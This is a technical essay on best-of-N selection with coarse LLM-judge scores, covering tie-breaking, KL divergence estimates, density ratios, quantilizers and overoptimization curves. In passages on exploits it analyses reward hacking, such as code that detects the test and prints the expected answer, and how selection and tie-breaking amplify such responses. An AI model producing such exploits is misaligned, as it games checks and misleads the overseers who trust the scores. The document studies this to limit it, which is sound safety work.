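The judge's expected score almost never ties, so using it to break ties raises the total divergence to the formula's value. Replacing the whole-number score with it gives the same total but a different policy. Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and another a 40% probability of a 5, 35% of a 4 and 25% of a 3. The second response has the higher most likely score (5 against 4), but the first has the higher expected score (4.4 against 4.15). The second response therefore beats the first if the expected score only breaks ties, but loses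 to it if the expected score replaces the whole-number score.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and marked each one pass or fail up to 50 times. A solution's score was its share of passes. When the three highest-scoring solutions were within 5% of one another and disagreed on the final answer, the model compared each pair 100 times, and the solution with the most wins became the final choice.

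| Benchmark | Without playoff | With playoff | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 457 | 467 | 460 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 125 | 135 | 118 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 94 | 97 | 75 |

On MATH, selecting by score alone did slightly worse than taking the most common answer, but adding the playoff improved it. The top three solutions per problem had scores averaging nearly 90%, which left little room for the scores to separate them. Each figure comes from a single run because runs at this scale are expensive.

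A playoff between three tied candidates chosen at random also limits the divergence. The within-level divergence can't exceed 0.43 nats, the formula's value for N = 3, however many candidates tie. A playoff among all 13 or so tied candidates at N = 64 could add as much as 1.57 nats.

### What the extra divergence buys

Whether a content-based tie-break improves quality depends on how its criterion correlates with quality among responses that the judge scores equally. If length and quality are jointly normal within the top level, with correlation ρ, then at N = 64 the "longest wins" rule raises average length by 1.64 standard deviations and average quality by 1.64ρ. The same divergence therefore produces a quality gain of 0.33 standard deviations when ρ is 0.2 and an equal loss when ρ is −0.2.

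Direct comparisons and expected scores are better supported as tie-breakers than length, since both separate many tied pairs correctly. Length is easier to justify when the tied responses are known to be equally good in the most important respect. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives shorter correct solutions a higher reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way made its answers much shorter while nearly preserving its accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the method because the paper reports the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that lost at most one point on a validation set.

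A tie-break that is right more than half the time can still increase the risk from the judge's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a judge's error on random pairs of ordinary responses. A wrong preference counts as one error, and a tie counts as half an error if one response is truly better. Breaking ties therefore reduces this error if the tie-break is right on more than half of the tied pairs. If no two responses are truly equal in quality, the five-level judge's tie rate of 0.275 contributes 0.138 to its error, and a tie-break that is right 60% of the time reduces this to 0.110.

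The damage the error can do also depends on the largest density ratio. Sriraman and Block use the fact that if selection makes no response more than M times as likely, the judge's error on winners is at most M times its error on ordinary responses. With random tie-breaking, the five-level judge never makes a response more than five times as likely. A strict order raises this limit to N, because the top response in that order wins whenever it appears. At N = 64, the tie-break in the example removes a fifth of the error from ties but multiplies the limit by almost 13. This is a worst-case bound, and the real outcome depends on whether the tie-break's mistakes cluster among the responses it ranks highest. A tie-break by length might well have this problem, since a somewhat longer answer may be more complete while the longest ones are padded.

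Sriraman and Block's remedy resembles a coarse judge with random tie-breaking. Their selector draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, breaking ties at random. As N grows, this approaches a random draw from the best 1/M of the reference policy, so the largest density ratio stays at about M. The five-level judge with random tie-breaking has the same limit as this selector with M = 5. Choosing the longest of the tied candidates instead removes this bound on the density ratio.

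### When winners become training data

The effect of a tie-breaking rule can accumulate when a model is repeatedly trained on the winning responses. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection from a best-of-N policy is the same as best-of-N² selection from the original policy. If a model learns its best-of-4 policy perfectly in each of five rounds with the same judge, the result is equivalent to best-of-1,024 selection from the original model. When the five-level judge's ties are broken at random, the divergence from the original model levels off near 1.61 nats. If the longest tied response wins, the divergence reaches 5.93 nats, and in the example with normally distributed lengths, the average response grows from 300 to about 520 words. Virtually every response scores 5 under both rules, so the difference wouldn't show up in the judge's scores.

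Real training is messier, but rules of this kind do affect response length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model on pairs of its own responses, one chosen and one rejected, with the model itself as judge. For each prompt, the model generates seven responses and gives each up to 11 scores out of 5, which are averaged. The method then chooses the shortest response in a top tier of scores and rejects the longest in a bottom tier, to offset the judge's preference for long answers.

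A parameter sets the width of the tiers. At 0.4, if the scores run from 3 to 5, all responses scoring 4.2 or higher count as equally good, so the rule covers near-ties as well as exact ones. In the fourth round of training, responses averaged 2,003 characters at 0.4 and 2,212 with the length rule off. In a simpler version of the method, a setting of 0.3 cut the average from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, but its length-corrected win rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. The shorter responses therefore count as better only if the evaluator's preference for length is treated as a bias to remove.

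The same paper reports that scores on the five-point scale often tied and that responses increasingly approached the maximum score during training. The judge also became more lenient, raising its average score on a fixed set of responses from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. As top scores become more common, the level divergence available in each new round shrinks, and the tie-break has more influence on what the model learns.

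Making length a reward in itself can have much larger effects than using it to break ties. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that when the shortest reasoning trace was rewarded, the model stopped reasoning altogether. A second design, which penalized traces both shorter and longer than a target length, cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The final design used a one-sided penalty with no target length.

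Some training methods don't need a tie-break because they use every candidate's score instead of picking one winner. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on groups of eight responses and measured each response's reward relative to the rest of its group, so tied responses received the same relative reward. In their standard setup, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, and in 3% to 8% of groups all eight responses tied, which left no training signal. The Indic model's training avoided such groups by having the judge rank all 16 responses to a prompt without ties. This guarantees a training signal, but when the responses are equally good, the signal can only reflect noise or some feature of the text other than quality.

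*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also ranks tied responses, but gives the judge specific criteria. It groups a coding agent's attempts by whether they passed the tests, then has a model compare the attempts within each group. The model favors more progress toward a solution among failed attempts and cleaner behavior among successful ones.

### How published pipelines break ties

Pipelines that state a tie-breaking rule use different ones. Landesberg chose at random among the responses tied for the highest score. Zhou and colleagues did the same when judges compared responses in pairs. *Mid-Harness* (2026) selects actions for command-line agents by running a pairwise tournament. It breaks ties in the final score by the score from an earlier round, then breaks any remaining ties with random priorities from a fixed seed. The seed makes the result reproducible without making it depend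 on the text.

In their best-of-N experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a judge that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and they broke ties in favor of the response "generated first". This could mean the first response requested, which would make the rule content-blind, or the first to finish, which would favor short responses. The choice could matter for their comparison of best-of-N selection with other methods.

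Researchers who evaluate recommender systems have encountered the same problem. They check how high a system ranks a known good item, such as a film or product. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) explains that when this item ties with others, a deterministic sort lets the original order of the candidates affect its rank. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) recommends reporting how often ties occur and which rule breaks them, and shuffling the candidates to check whether a supposedly order-independent program still gives the same result.

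In best-of-N selection, shuffling the candidates before calling argmax also fixes the problem. The first tied candidate is then a random one, however the list was built, so the within-level divergence is zero.

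## Measuring the divergence from judge scores

Anyone who can sample from a model and run the judge can estimate the level divergence without token probabilities. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose prompts like those the selector will face, and draw M responses to each from the reference policy. These responses are the pilot sample.
2. Score each response once, with the same judge, instructions and scale that the selector uses.
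3. For each prompt, take the share of responses at score k as the estimate of p_k, and add up the shares from the lowest score to get F_k.
4. For each prompt, compute Σ_k p_k w_k log w_k at the chosen N, where w_k = (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N)/p_k, leaving out scores that never appeared.
5. Average the results over the prompts, and report the continuous-score formula beside the average.

Suppose a judge scores 20 responses to one prompt and gives one response a 1, two a 2, five a 3, eight a 4 and four a 5. These shares match those of the five-level judge, so at N = 16 the level divergence is 1.462 nats, while the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives 1.835 nats. If the judge always gives the same text the same score, the true divergence lies between these two values, and where it lies depends on the tie-breaking rule.

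A selector already in use scores N responses to every prompt. Saving all N scores instead of only the winner's provides a pilot sample with M = N without generating or scoring any more responses.

### One histogram per prompt

Pooling all the scores into one histogram and applying the expression once gives a wrong answer, which can be too high or too low. For example, if two prompts are equally common and a pass/fail judge passes half of the responses to one and 1% of the responses to the other, the pooled histogram shows a pass rate of 25.5%.

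| N | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | True average | Pooled histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 0.69 | 3.98 | 2.34 | 1.37 |

The pooled figure is almost three times too high at N = 16 and about 40% too low at N = 256. This figure describes a selector that pools the candidates for both prompts and keeps the best one, whichever prompt it answers. Once N is large, this selector would return an answer to the easy prompt 98% of the time. By the chain rule, 0.60 of its 1.37 nats of divergence come from swapping one prompt for the other, which a real selector cannot do. The hard prompt, where selection eventually changes the distribution most, gets only 2% of the weight.

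If every prompt has some responses with the judge's top score, the pooled ceiling is at most the average of the prompts' own ceilings, because −log is convex. Here the pooled ceiling is 1.37 nats and the true average is 2.65. The inequality can reverse when some prompts have no responses with the top score. In the earlier example, the judge gives every easy-prompt answer a 5 and every hard-prompt answer a 3. Selection changes nothing on either prompt, but the divergence computed from the pooled histogram approaches 0.69 nats.

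### Best-of-N as a KL radius

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) do nearly the same calculation, but to forecast how much human ratings will improve when a selector optimizes some other score. Their forecast is A√d + Bd, where d is the KL divergence from the reference distribution (their "KL radius"), A measures how well the score tracks human ratings, and B corrects for curvature in the gains as selection gets stronger. They estimate A and B from items that several people have rated.

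To place best-of-N selection on this curve, they take a scored pilot pool and compute each item's exact chance of winning among N random draws, with ties broken at random. The radius is the KL divergence of these chances from a uniform draw, and computing it requires no human ratings. The density ratio they derive for tied scores is the same as in the exact expression. They also note that ties limit the radius, which cannot exceed log(m/n_top) in a pool of m items with n_top tied at the top.

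Their measurements on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries with human ratings, show how much the source of the scores matters. The first three rows are medians over several sets of scores, with all the summaries pooled. The fourth is a mean based on the same human ratings, but with selection only among summaries of the same text.

| Scores | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
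| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.174 |
| GPT-4o, several judgments combined | 0.619 | 1.768 | 3.000 |
| One human rater, pooled | 0.549 | 1.233 | 1.266 |
| One human rater, per prompt | 0.436 | 0.989 | 1.207 |
| Continuous-score formula | 0.636 | 1.835 | 3.175 |

ROUGE-1 scores almost never tie, and their divergence matches the formula. The divergence for GPT-4o scores comes close because combining at least three judgments per summary splits many ties. With a single person's ratings, the divergence levels off early. Its median within prompts is 1.386 nats, or log 4, which is the maximum when a quarter of the candidates share the top score.

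Choi and colleagues checked their forecast only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-N selection usually exceeds that even at N = 2, where the formula gives 0.193. Of 2,101 combinations of score set and N, only four fell within the range. All four were best-of-2 selections using an expert's ratings, with 85% to 89% of the summaries sharing the top score and a ceiling on divergence of 0.12 to 0.16 nats. Their main analysis also pools items across prompts, which they note can change how often each prompt appears. They treat the per-prompt results as a separate check, but anyone measuring a real selector needs the per-prompt version.

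### An estimator that uses the selected text

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only one number from each run, the reference policy's probability of the selected response. Calling this probability ε, they estimate the divergence as

(1 − (1−ε)^N) · log((1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε) + (1−ε)^N · (log N − (N−1)/N + (N−1) log(1−ε)).

The expression assumes that the selected response is the best one possible and that no responses below it are tied. If ε is the probability of the best response, the result is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. In practice the best response is unknown, so the estimate uses the probability of the winning response and averages the result over runs. This average is conjectured never to fall below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this, but there is no proof.

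The estimator was tested with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a few hand-picked prompts, with rewards for either likely or short responses. On prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", it was much closer to the true divergence than the formula, which was already too high at N of about 20.

The estimator fails for long responses scored by an LLM judge. If each token in a 300-token response has probability 0.7, the whole response has probability below 10^−46. With ε that small, the first term vanishes and the second becomes log N − (N−1)/N, so the estimator returns the continuous-score formula whether the judge has five score levels, two or only one. The estimator relies on every response having its own reward, in which case a tiny ε does mean that ties are rare. With a coarse judge, a response's probability doesn't indicate how many other responses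 share its score.

Defining ε as the probability of the winner's score level, instead of the winner's text, fixes the problem. The table compares the two definitions for the five-level judge with random tie-breaking.

| N | Exact divergence | Using the text's probability | Using the level's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
| 16 | 1.462 | 1.835 | 1.478 |
| 64 | 1.609 | 3.175 | 1.609 |

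The repaired estimator is useful when only the winner's score and its approximate frequency are known. With the full histogram for a prompt, the exact expression takes no more work, so the estimator is unnecessary.

Text probabilities also cause a smaller problem. Samplers often sharpen the model's distribution with a temperature below 1 or drop unlikely tokens, so the model's raw probability for a text differs from the sampler's probability of producing it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in one of their experiments, which reweights sampled responses by raw probabilities. A score histogram avoids the mismatch as long as the pilot and the selector use the same sampling settings.

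### What a small pilot cannot settle

A score that never appears among M pilot responses may still have a probability of up to about 3/M. A score with probability 3/M would be missing from about 5% of such pilots, since (1 − 3/M)^M is close to e^−3, and rarer scores would be missing more often. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) uses the fact that an event with a probability of at most 1/M is absent from M draws at least a quarter of the time.

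Suppose a pass/fail judge fails all 100 pilot responses to a prompt. The histogram has one level, so the estimated divergence is zero for every N. But the data are compatible with any pass rate from 0 to 3%. The true divergence could therefore be as high as 0.07 nats at N = 4, 0.70 at N = 16 and 4.0 at N = 256, so the estimate of zero is close enough for best-of-4 selection but may be far too low for best-of-256.

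McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method guarantees a lower bound on a KL divergence without assumptions about the distributions, that bound will almost never exceed log M nats with M reference samples, even when the other distribution is known exactly. The theorem doesn't apply directly here, because the best-of-N policy is a function of the reference policy and isn't known in advance. But the same obstacle remains, because a rare event missing from the sample can change the divergence.

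More prompts do not make up for too few responses per prompt. The same problem arises when estimating pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a coding or math problem succeeds. Under a pass/fail judge, this is also the chance that best-of-k selection returns a pass. The standard unbiased estimate is the share of k-attempt subsets of the sample that contain a success, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it requires at least k attempts per problem. With fewer attempts, one has to extrapolate with a model.

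*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of difficulty. These are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is a problem's success rate. For k above n, pass@k can therefore take a range of values, even with unlimited problems, so extrapolating with a fitted curve means choosing one of those values by assumption.

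In the extreme case of one score per prompt, a pilot on the two-prompt example gives only the average pass rate of 25.5%, which is all the pooled histogram contains. It can't distinguish a mixture of easy and hard prompts from a set in which every prompt has a 25.5% pass rate. A second score per prompt adds the average of p², which separates those two cases but still leaves many other mixtures indistinguishable.

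The histogram estimate also has a bias that averaging over prompts doesn't remove. With 16 pilot scores per prompt from the five-level judge, the estimated ceiling averages 1.68 nats, while the true ceiling is 1.61. Estimates for single prompts have a standard deviation of about half a nat. Over a thousand prompts this scatter nearly cancels, but the 0.07-nat excess remains. No formula applied to M scores can be unbiased for every judge, because the expected value of any such formula is a polynomial in the score probabilities and the divergence contains logarithms.

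A fine scale needs an even larger pilot. A pilot of 16 responses with 16 different scores can't give an estimate above log 16, or 2.77 nats, although the true value at N = 64 may be 3.17. This limit comes from the size of the pilot, not from the judge.

### Density ratios from ranks

Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the density ratio of each response directly, so that they can predict the accuracy of best-of-N selection from records in which only one response per prompt has a known reward. For each prompt, they draw and score a further pool of M responses. They then calculate how often the recorded response would win against N − 1 members of the pool, averaged over every possible choice of those members. Multiplying this average by N gives an unbiased estimate of the density ratio when M is at least N − 1.

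The density ratio remains valid for tied scores if ties are broken at random, but another part of their method relies on their assumption that different responses have different scores. To predict the winner's average reward, they sum over the distinct texts in the pool, weighting each by the share of N-response subsets in which its score is the highest. If ten different texts score 5, each gets the full weight for that score, so the sum counts that weight ten times. Summing over distinct scores, and using the average predicted reward at each score, corrects this. They already average over tied responses this way in a proof in their appendix.

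The ratios also give another estimate of the KL divergence: the average of ŵ log ŵ over pilot responses, where ŵ is a response's estimated ratio. Because x log x is convex and ŵ is unbiased, this estimate is never too low on average. With the smallest possible pool, its average equals Phan and colleagues' bound from the number of ties, which is 0.973 nats for the five-level judge at N = 4. As the pool grows, the average falls toward the exact value of 0.563 nats. The histogram estimate can be too low if the top score is missing from the pilot, so a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the pilot is too small. The ratio method works only up to N = M + 1.

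Schweisthal and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using three small language models and two reward models to select responses. They stored 512 responses per problem and considered values of N from 1 to 256. At N = 256, the formula gives a divergence of 4.55 nats with either reward model, but the effects on accuracy were very different. For Qwen3.5-4B, best-of-256 selection raised accuracy by 3.1 points with the better reward model and lowered it by 1.5 points with the other.

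In the second case, the best choice was N = 1. Picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful value in 73% of runs and lost 0.82 points on average. A more cautious rule, which moves away from N = 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero, chose a harmful value in 14% of runs and lost 0.19 points. With the better reward model, the cautious rule gained only 2.2 of the available 3.1 points.

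Estimates get less precise as N grows because fewer recorded responses resemble the ones best-of-N would likely select. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision, fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. At N = 256, nominal 95% confidence intervals from the main estimator contained the true accuracy 75% to 90% of the time in the main tests.

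These experiments used reward models with real-valued scores, so they don't show how the method performs with a judge that ties often. It should keep a larger effective share of the sample with such a judge. Choi and colleagues give that share as one over the average squared density ratio, which for untied scores is (2N−1)/N², or 0.8% at N = 256. With the five-level judge and random tie-breaking, the share levels off at 20%, the fraction of responses with the top score. That would leave an effective sample of about 795 of the 3,973 prompts, because the winners are ordinary responses that score 5, as a fifth of the records already do.

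### What the scores leave out

A score histogram is the same whichever tied candidate the selector keeps, so it contains no information about the within-level divergence. Theory already gives that divergence when ties are broken by a documented random draw or a strict ranking of all texts. Intermediate cases are harder, such as a list whose order partly depends on response length. For these, one can record all the tied candidates and compare the winner with their average on features such as length. A consistent difference proves that the rule isn't content-blind, but the absence of one is evidence only about the features that were checked.

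When the judge is noisy, one score per response also isn't enough to determine how far the level divergence exceeds the responses' own divergence under random tie-breaking. Scoring each pilot response more than once brings the estimate closer to the responses' own divergence. The estimate is the average of w log w over the responses, where w is the average of the ratios w_k for a response's scores. In the earlier example of a pass/fail judge that errs on a fifth of responses, the estimate at N = 4 is 0.459 nats with one score per response and 0.312 with two, and it approaches the true value of 0.145 as the number of scores grows.

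## Whether coarse scores over- or understate optimization pressure

With 64 candidates and random tie-breaking, the five-level judge produces a divergence of 1.609 nats, while the continuous-score formula gives 3.175. The formula therefore overstates the divergence, but whether it overstates optimization pressure depends on what "pressure" means. The term can mean at least four things, and coarse scores affect them differently.

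The simplest measure of optimization pressure is the number of candidates, N, which reflects effort. KL divergence measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of responses. The largest density ratio measures how much selection can increase the probability of any one response, including one that the judge overrates. The win rate is the chance that the judge prefers a selected response to an ordinary one, with a tie counting as half a win. It measures how much selection improves responses according to the judge.

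When scores never tie, N determines the other three measures. The largest density ratio is N, and the win rate is N/(N+1). Beirami and colleagues explain the win rate by adding one ordinary response to the N candidates. Each of the N+1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the extra response beats the selected one with probability 1/(N+1). They also prove that ties can only lower this win rate.

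With a coarse judge and a content-blind tie-break, responses with the top score gain the most. Their density ratio is

(1 − (1−p)^N) / p,

where p is the top-level mass. The numerator is the chance that at least one candidate gets the top score. Since it can't exceed 1, no response ever becomes more than 1/p times as likely. The table compares the five-level judge, for which p is 0.20, with a judge whose scores never tie.

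| N | Largest ratio, no ties | Largest ratio, five levels | Win rate, no ties | Win rate, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.95 | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 16 | 4.86 | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| 64 | 64 | 5.00 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.00 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

The win rate levels off at 1 − p/2, which is 90% here. With enough candidates, the winner always scores 5, so it beats the 80% of ordinary responses that score lower and ties with the other 20%. The limit would also be 90% under a finer judge that kept the order of the five levels, because the selected 5s are ordinary 5s and would beat another ordinary 5 half the time. The limit is therefore not an artifact of counting ties as half.

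### The argument that the formula overstates pressure

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selection does harm by making responses that the judge overrates more likely.
2. The selector breaks ties without regard to the text.
3. A substantial share p of ordinary responses gets the top score.
4. Given 2 and 3, no response becomes more than 1/p times as likely, and the divergence never exceeds log(1/p).
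5. The formula passes log(1/p) at a moderate N and keeps growing.
6. Therefore, at large N the formula overstates the pressure that can do harm.

Steps 4 and 5 are mathematics. Premise 2 holds for many pipelines, and Gondara and colleagues describe random tie-breaking as standard practice when judge scores are used to select responses for a training set.

A score ceiling can limit how often best-of-N selection returns an exploit, which is a response that earns the top score without deserving it, such as code that detects the test and prints the expected answer. Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit before selection. If a judge with continuous scores ranks exploits above everything else, selection returns one whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 6.2% of the time at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. The five-level judge gives exploits a 5, as it does a fifth of all responses.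 With random tie-breaking, selection makes an exploit at most five times as likely, so it returns one 0.5% of the time at both N = 64 and N = 1,000.

The coarse judge limits the exploit only because it gives other responses the same score of 5. For the same reason, it can select an exploit more often than a continuous judge would, if it is one that the continuous judge would rank high but not near the very top. At N = 64, continuous scores give a response of rank u a density ratio of 64u^63. This exceeds the five-level judge's ratio of about 5 only if u is above 0.96, so coarse scores protect only against exploits above that rank. An exploit at the 90th percentile would have a ratio of 0.08, so the continuous judge would select it less than once in 10,000 sets. The five-level judge would still give it a 5 and select it 50 times in 10,000.

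### Where the argument fails

The premise about tie-breaking is easy to violate by accident. If exploits tend to be long and the selector keeps the longest of the tied candidates, the exploit can win whenever it appears, bringing back the rates of 6.2% and 63%. The same happens under random tie-breaking if the exploit has the top score level to itself. For example, if the judge's scale has a sixth level that only the exploit reaches, the top-level mass is 0.001 instead of 0.20, and the largest density ratio can rise to 1,000. Honest responses still tie as often as before, so neither the overall tie rate nor a small pilot would reveal the problem.

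The assumption that top scores are common fails on hard prompts, where the judge is also most likely to be wrong. If a model can't solve a math problem, every top score is a mistake by the judge. If a pass/fail judge wrongly passes 1% of incorrect answers, best-of-64 selection has a 47% chance of returning one that wrongly passed. The density ratio for those answers is 47, not far below the maximum of 64 for continuous scores. An average over prompts can hide this. In the earlier example, half the responses pass on one prompt and 1% pass on the other. The average divergence at N = 64 is only 1.10 nats, but the largest ratio is 2 on the easy prompt and 47 on the hard one.

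Divergence is a poor measure of harm even when it is computed correctly. At N = 64, breaking every tie in the exploit's favor makes the exploit twelve times as common as it is under random tie-breaking, but raises the divergence only from 1.61 to 1.71 nats. Breaking ties alphabetically raises the divergence to 3.17 nats and need not change the exploit's rate at all. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little KL divergence, and they warn that other changes can add divergence without affecting the reward.

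*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for reinforcement learning with a theorem. It models a faulty reward as a reshuffling of the true one, so the scores keep the same overall distribution but go to the wrong responses. The divergence of the optimized policy is the same whether the reward ranks responses perfectly or exactly backwards. Quality depends almost entirely on the ranking near the top. A reward that reverses the order of only the best responses looks acceptable at small divergences but fails badly at larger ones. One that ranks only the top 10% correctly performs almost as well as a perfect reward at moderate divergences.

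We can apply their reshuffling to best-of-64 selection with three judges. All three correctly separate the top fifth of responses from the rest, but each treats that fifth differently.

| Treatment of the top fifth | Divergence, in nats | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| Tied, random draw | 1.61 | 90.0% |
| Ranked exactly backwards | 3.17 | 81.5% |

Tying the top fifth loses 8.5 points if the finer ranking would have been right and saves 8.5 points if it would have been backwards. Coarse scores thus hedge against errors at the top of the ranking. Whether the hedge is worthwhile depends on how accurate the finer ranking would be, which neither divergence measures.

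Ties between strong responses can substantially reduce the gains from optimization. Zhang and colleagues study rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one, and find that a rubric can easily leave an excellent response tied with a merely great one. They had a model compare pairs of great responses and add criteria that distinguished them. Reinforcement learning with the original rubrics produced a model that beat a fixed opponent on 31.3% of general prompts and 21.7% of medical ones. With rubrics refined on four varied pairs, the model won on 39.7% and 34.4%. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, which favors the method somewhat, but scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

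### Quantilizers and thresholds

When best-of-N selection reaches the top score and breaks ties without regard to content, it is ordinary sampling restricted to the responses with that score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule of this kind for software agents, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility may find a strange and destructive strategy that its utility function rates highly. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. Strange strategies are rare in the base distribution and stay fairly rare after selection.

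Taylor's guarantee rests on the largest density ratio, because a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if every action has a nonnegative cost, even one the designers may be unable to measure, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer the factor is 10. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The five-level judge with random tie-breaking approaches a 0.2-quantilizer of the model's ordinary responses, and the exploit in the example rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, exactly the fivefold increase that the guarantee allows.

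But the designers of a quantilizer choose q, whereas with a coarse judge q is whatever fraction of responses happens to get the top score, and it varies by prompt. If 79% of responses to a prompt get the top score, the factor is 1.27 and selection does almost nothing. If one in 1,000 does, the factor is 1,000 and the guarantee gives almost no protection. A quantilizer also can't distinguish between responses that a coarse judge scores the same. If it is set to return the top 10% but 20% of responses get the top score of 5, it has to choose at random among all of them, so its real factor is 5 rather than 10.

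The guarantee is also relative, so if ordinary responses already do serious harm once in a million times, selection may do it five times in a million. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extreme utilities, and that everything depends on the base distribution. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing a generative model yields few bits of optimization for a lot of compute, so a bigger model would probably be a better use of that compute. Restricting responses to the top fifth amounts to 2.3 bits and takes five draws on average. Each further bit doubles both the number of draws and the factor in the guarantee.

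Sriraman and Block's selector, which returns a random response from the top 1/M of the candidates, follows the same rule. They derive it by finding the policy that maximizes the average judge score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the reference policy's. That policy has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M) under the judge's scores, and their selector with N candidates comes within 1/N of that.

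They also show how much such a cap can limit a policy. If the goal is to return only the best 1% of responses, a cap of 5 gives those responses at most 5% of the probability, leaving at least 95% for worse ones. A coarse judge may be imposing such a cap even when users generate 64 candidates to get a better response. Gains from selection can also be small for other reasons, and the judge in Landesberg's main benchmark recovered only 21% of the possible improvement from four candidates.

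Sampling until a response scores 5 gives exactly this restricted distribution. If an ordinary response meets a selector's threshold with probability w, the divergence is log(1/w), and Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is 1 − w/2. They also give a way to estimate the divergence without knowing w. If the selector stops at draw m, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m−1), or zero if the first draw succeeds. A run that stops at the fifth draw gives 2.08 nats. For a threshold of 5 under the five-level judge, the estimates average log 5, or 1.61 nats, across runs.

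A lower threshold is less attractive. Accepting any response that scores 4 or 5 gives a divergence of 0.511 nats and a win rate of 70%. Best-of-3 selection with the same judge has a lower divergence, 0.388 nats, and a higher win rate, 72.5%, because it picks a 5 over a 4 when it has both. A threshold at the top score doesn't lose this information, since there are no higher scores to distinguish.

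Whether the limiting policy is efficient depends on how pressure is measured. Measured by divergence, the ties are slightly inefficient, because continuous-score selection reaches the same 1.609 nats at about N = 12.5 with a win rate of 92.6%, compared with 90% for the coarse judge. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the continuous-score curve is the best that best-of-N selection can do at any given divergence, whatever the reference policy. But the ties are an advantage for limiting the amplification of rare mistakes, because the largest density ratio is 5 with the coarse judge and 12.5 with continuous scores at N = 12.5. Keeping the ratio to 5 with continuous scores requires best-of-5 selection, which has a win rate of only 83.3%.

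### Overoptimization curves and their horizontal axis

Much of the interest in divergence comes from the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward under best-of-N selection followed the curve

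R = d(α − βd),

where α measures the initial gain and β the rate at which overoptimization sets in. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). They chose the best-of-N form from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000. Their reward models gave real-valued scores, so the continuous-score formula was a reasonable choice for the horizontal axis.

An integer judge would distort such a plot. Suppose the true reward follows the curve with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, so that it peaks at 2.8 nats. With continuous scores, the reward falls to 0.66 at N = 1,000 and 0.16 at N = 60,000. If the same curve applies to the five-level judge, the reward rises to 0.79 and stays there, because the policy stops changing at 1.61 nats. On an axis drawn with the formula, that flat line extends to 10 nats, so the judge appears to withstand heavy optimization even though the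 policy never reached the 2.8 nats at which the decline would begin.

A flat curve can also have other causes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and saw the true reward level off while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in true quality. They attribute the plateau to a penalty on KL divergence during training. Their policies were still raising the reward model's score, whereas a selector that has reached a coarse judge's top score is improving neither the score nor true quality.

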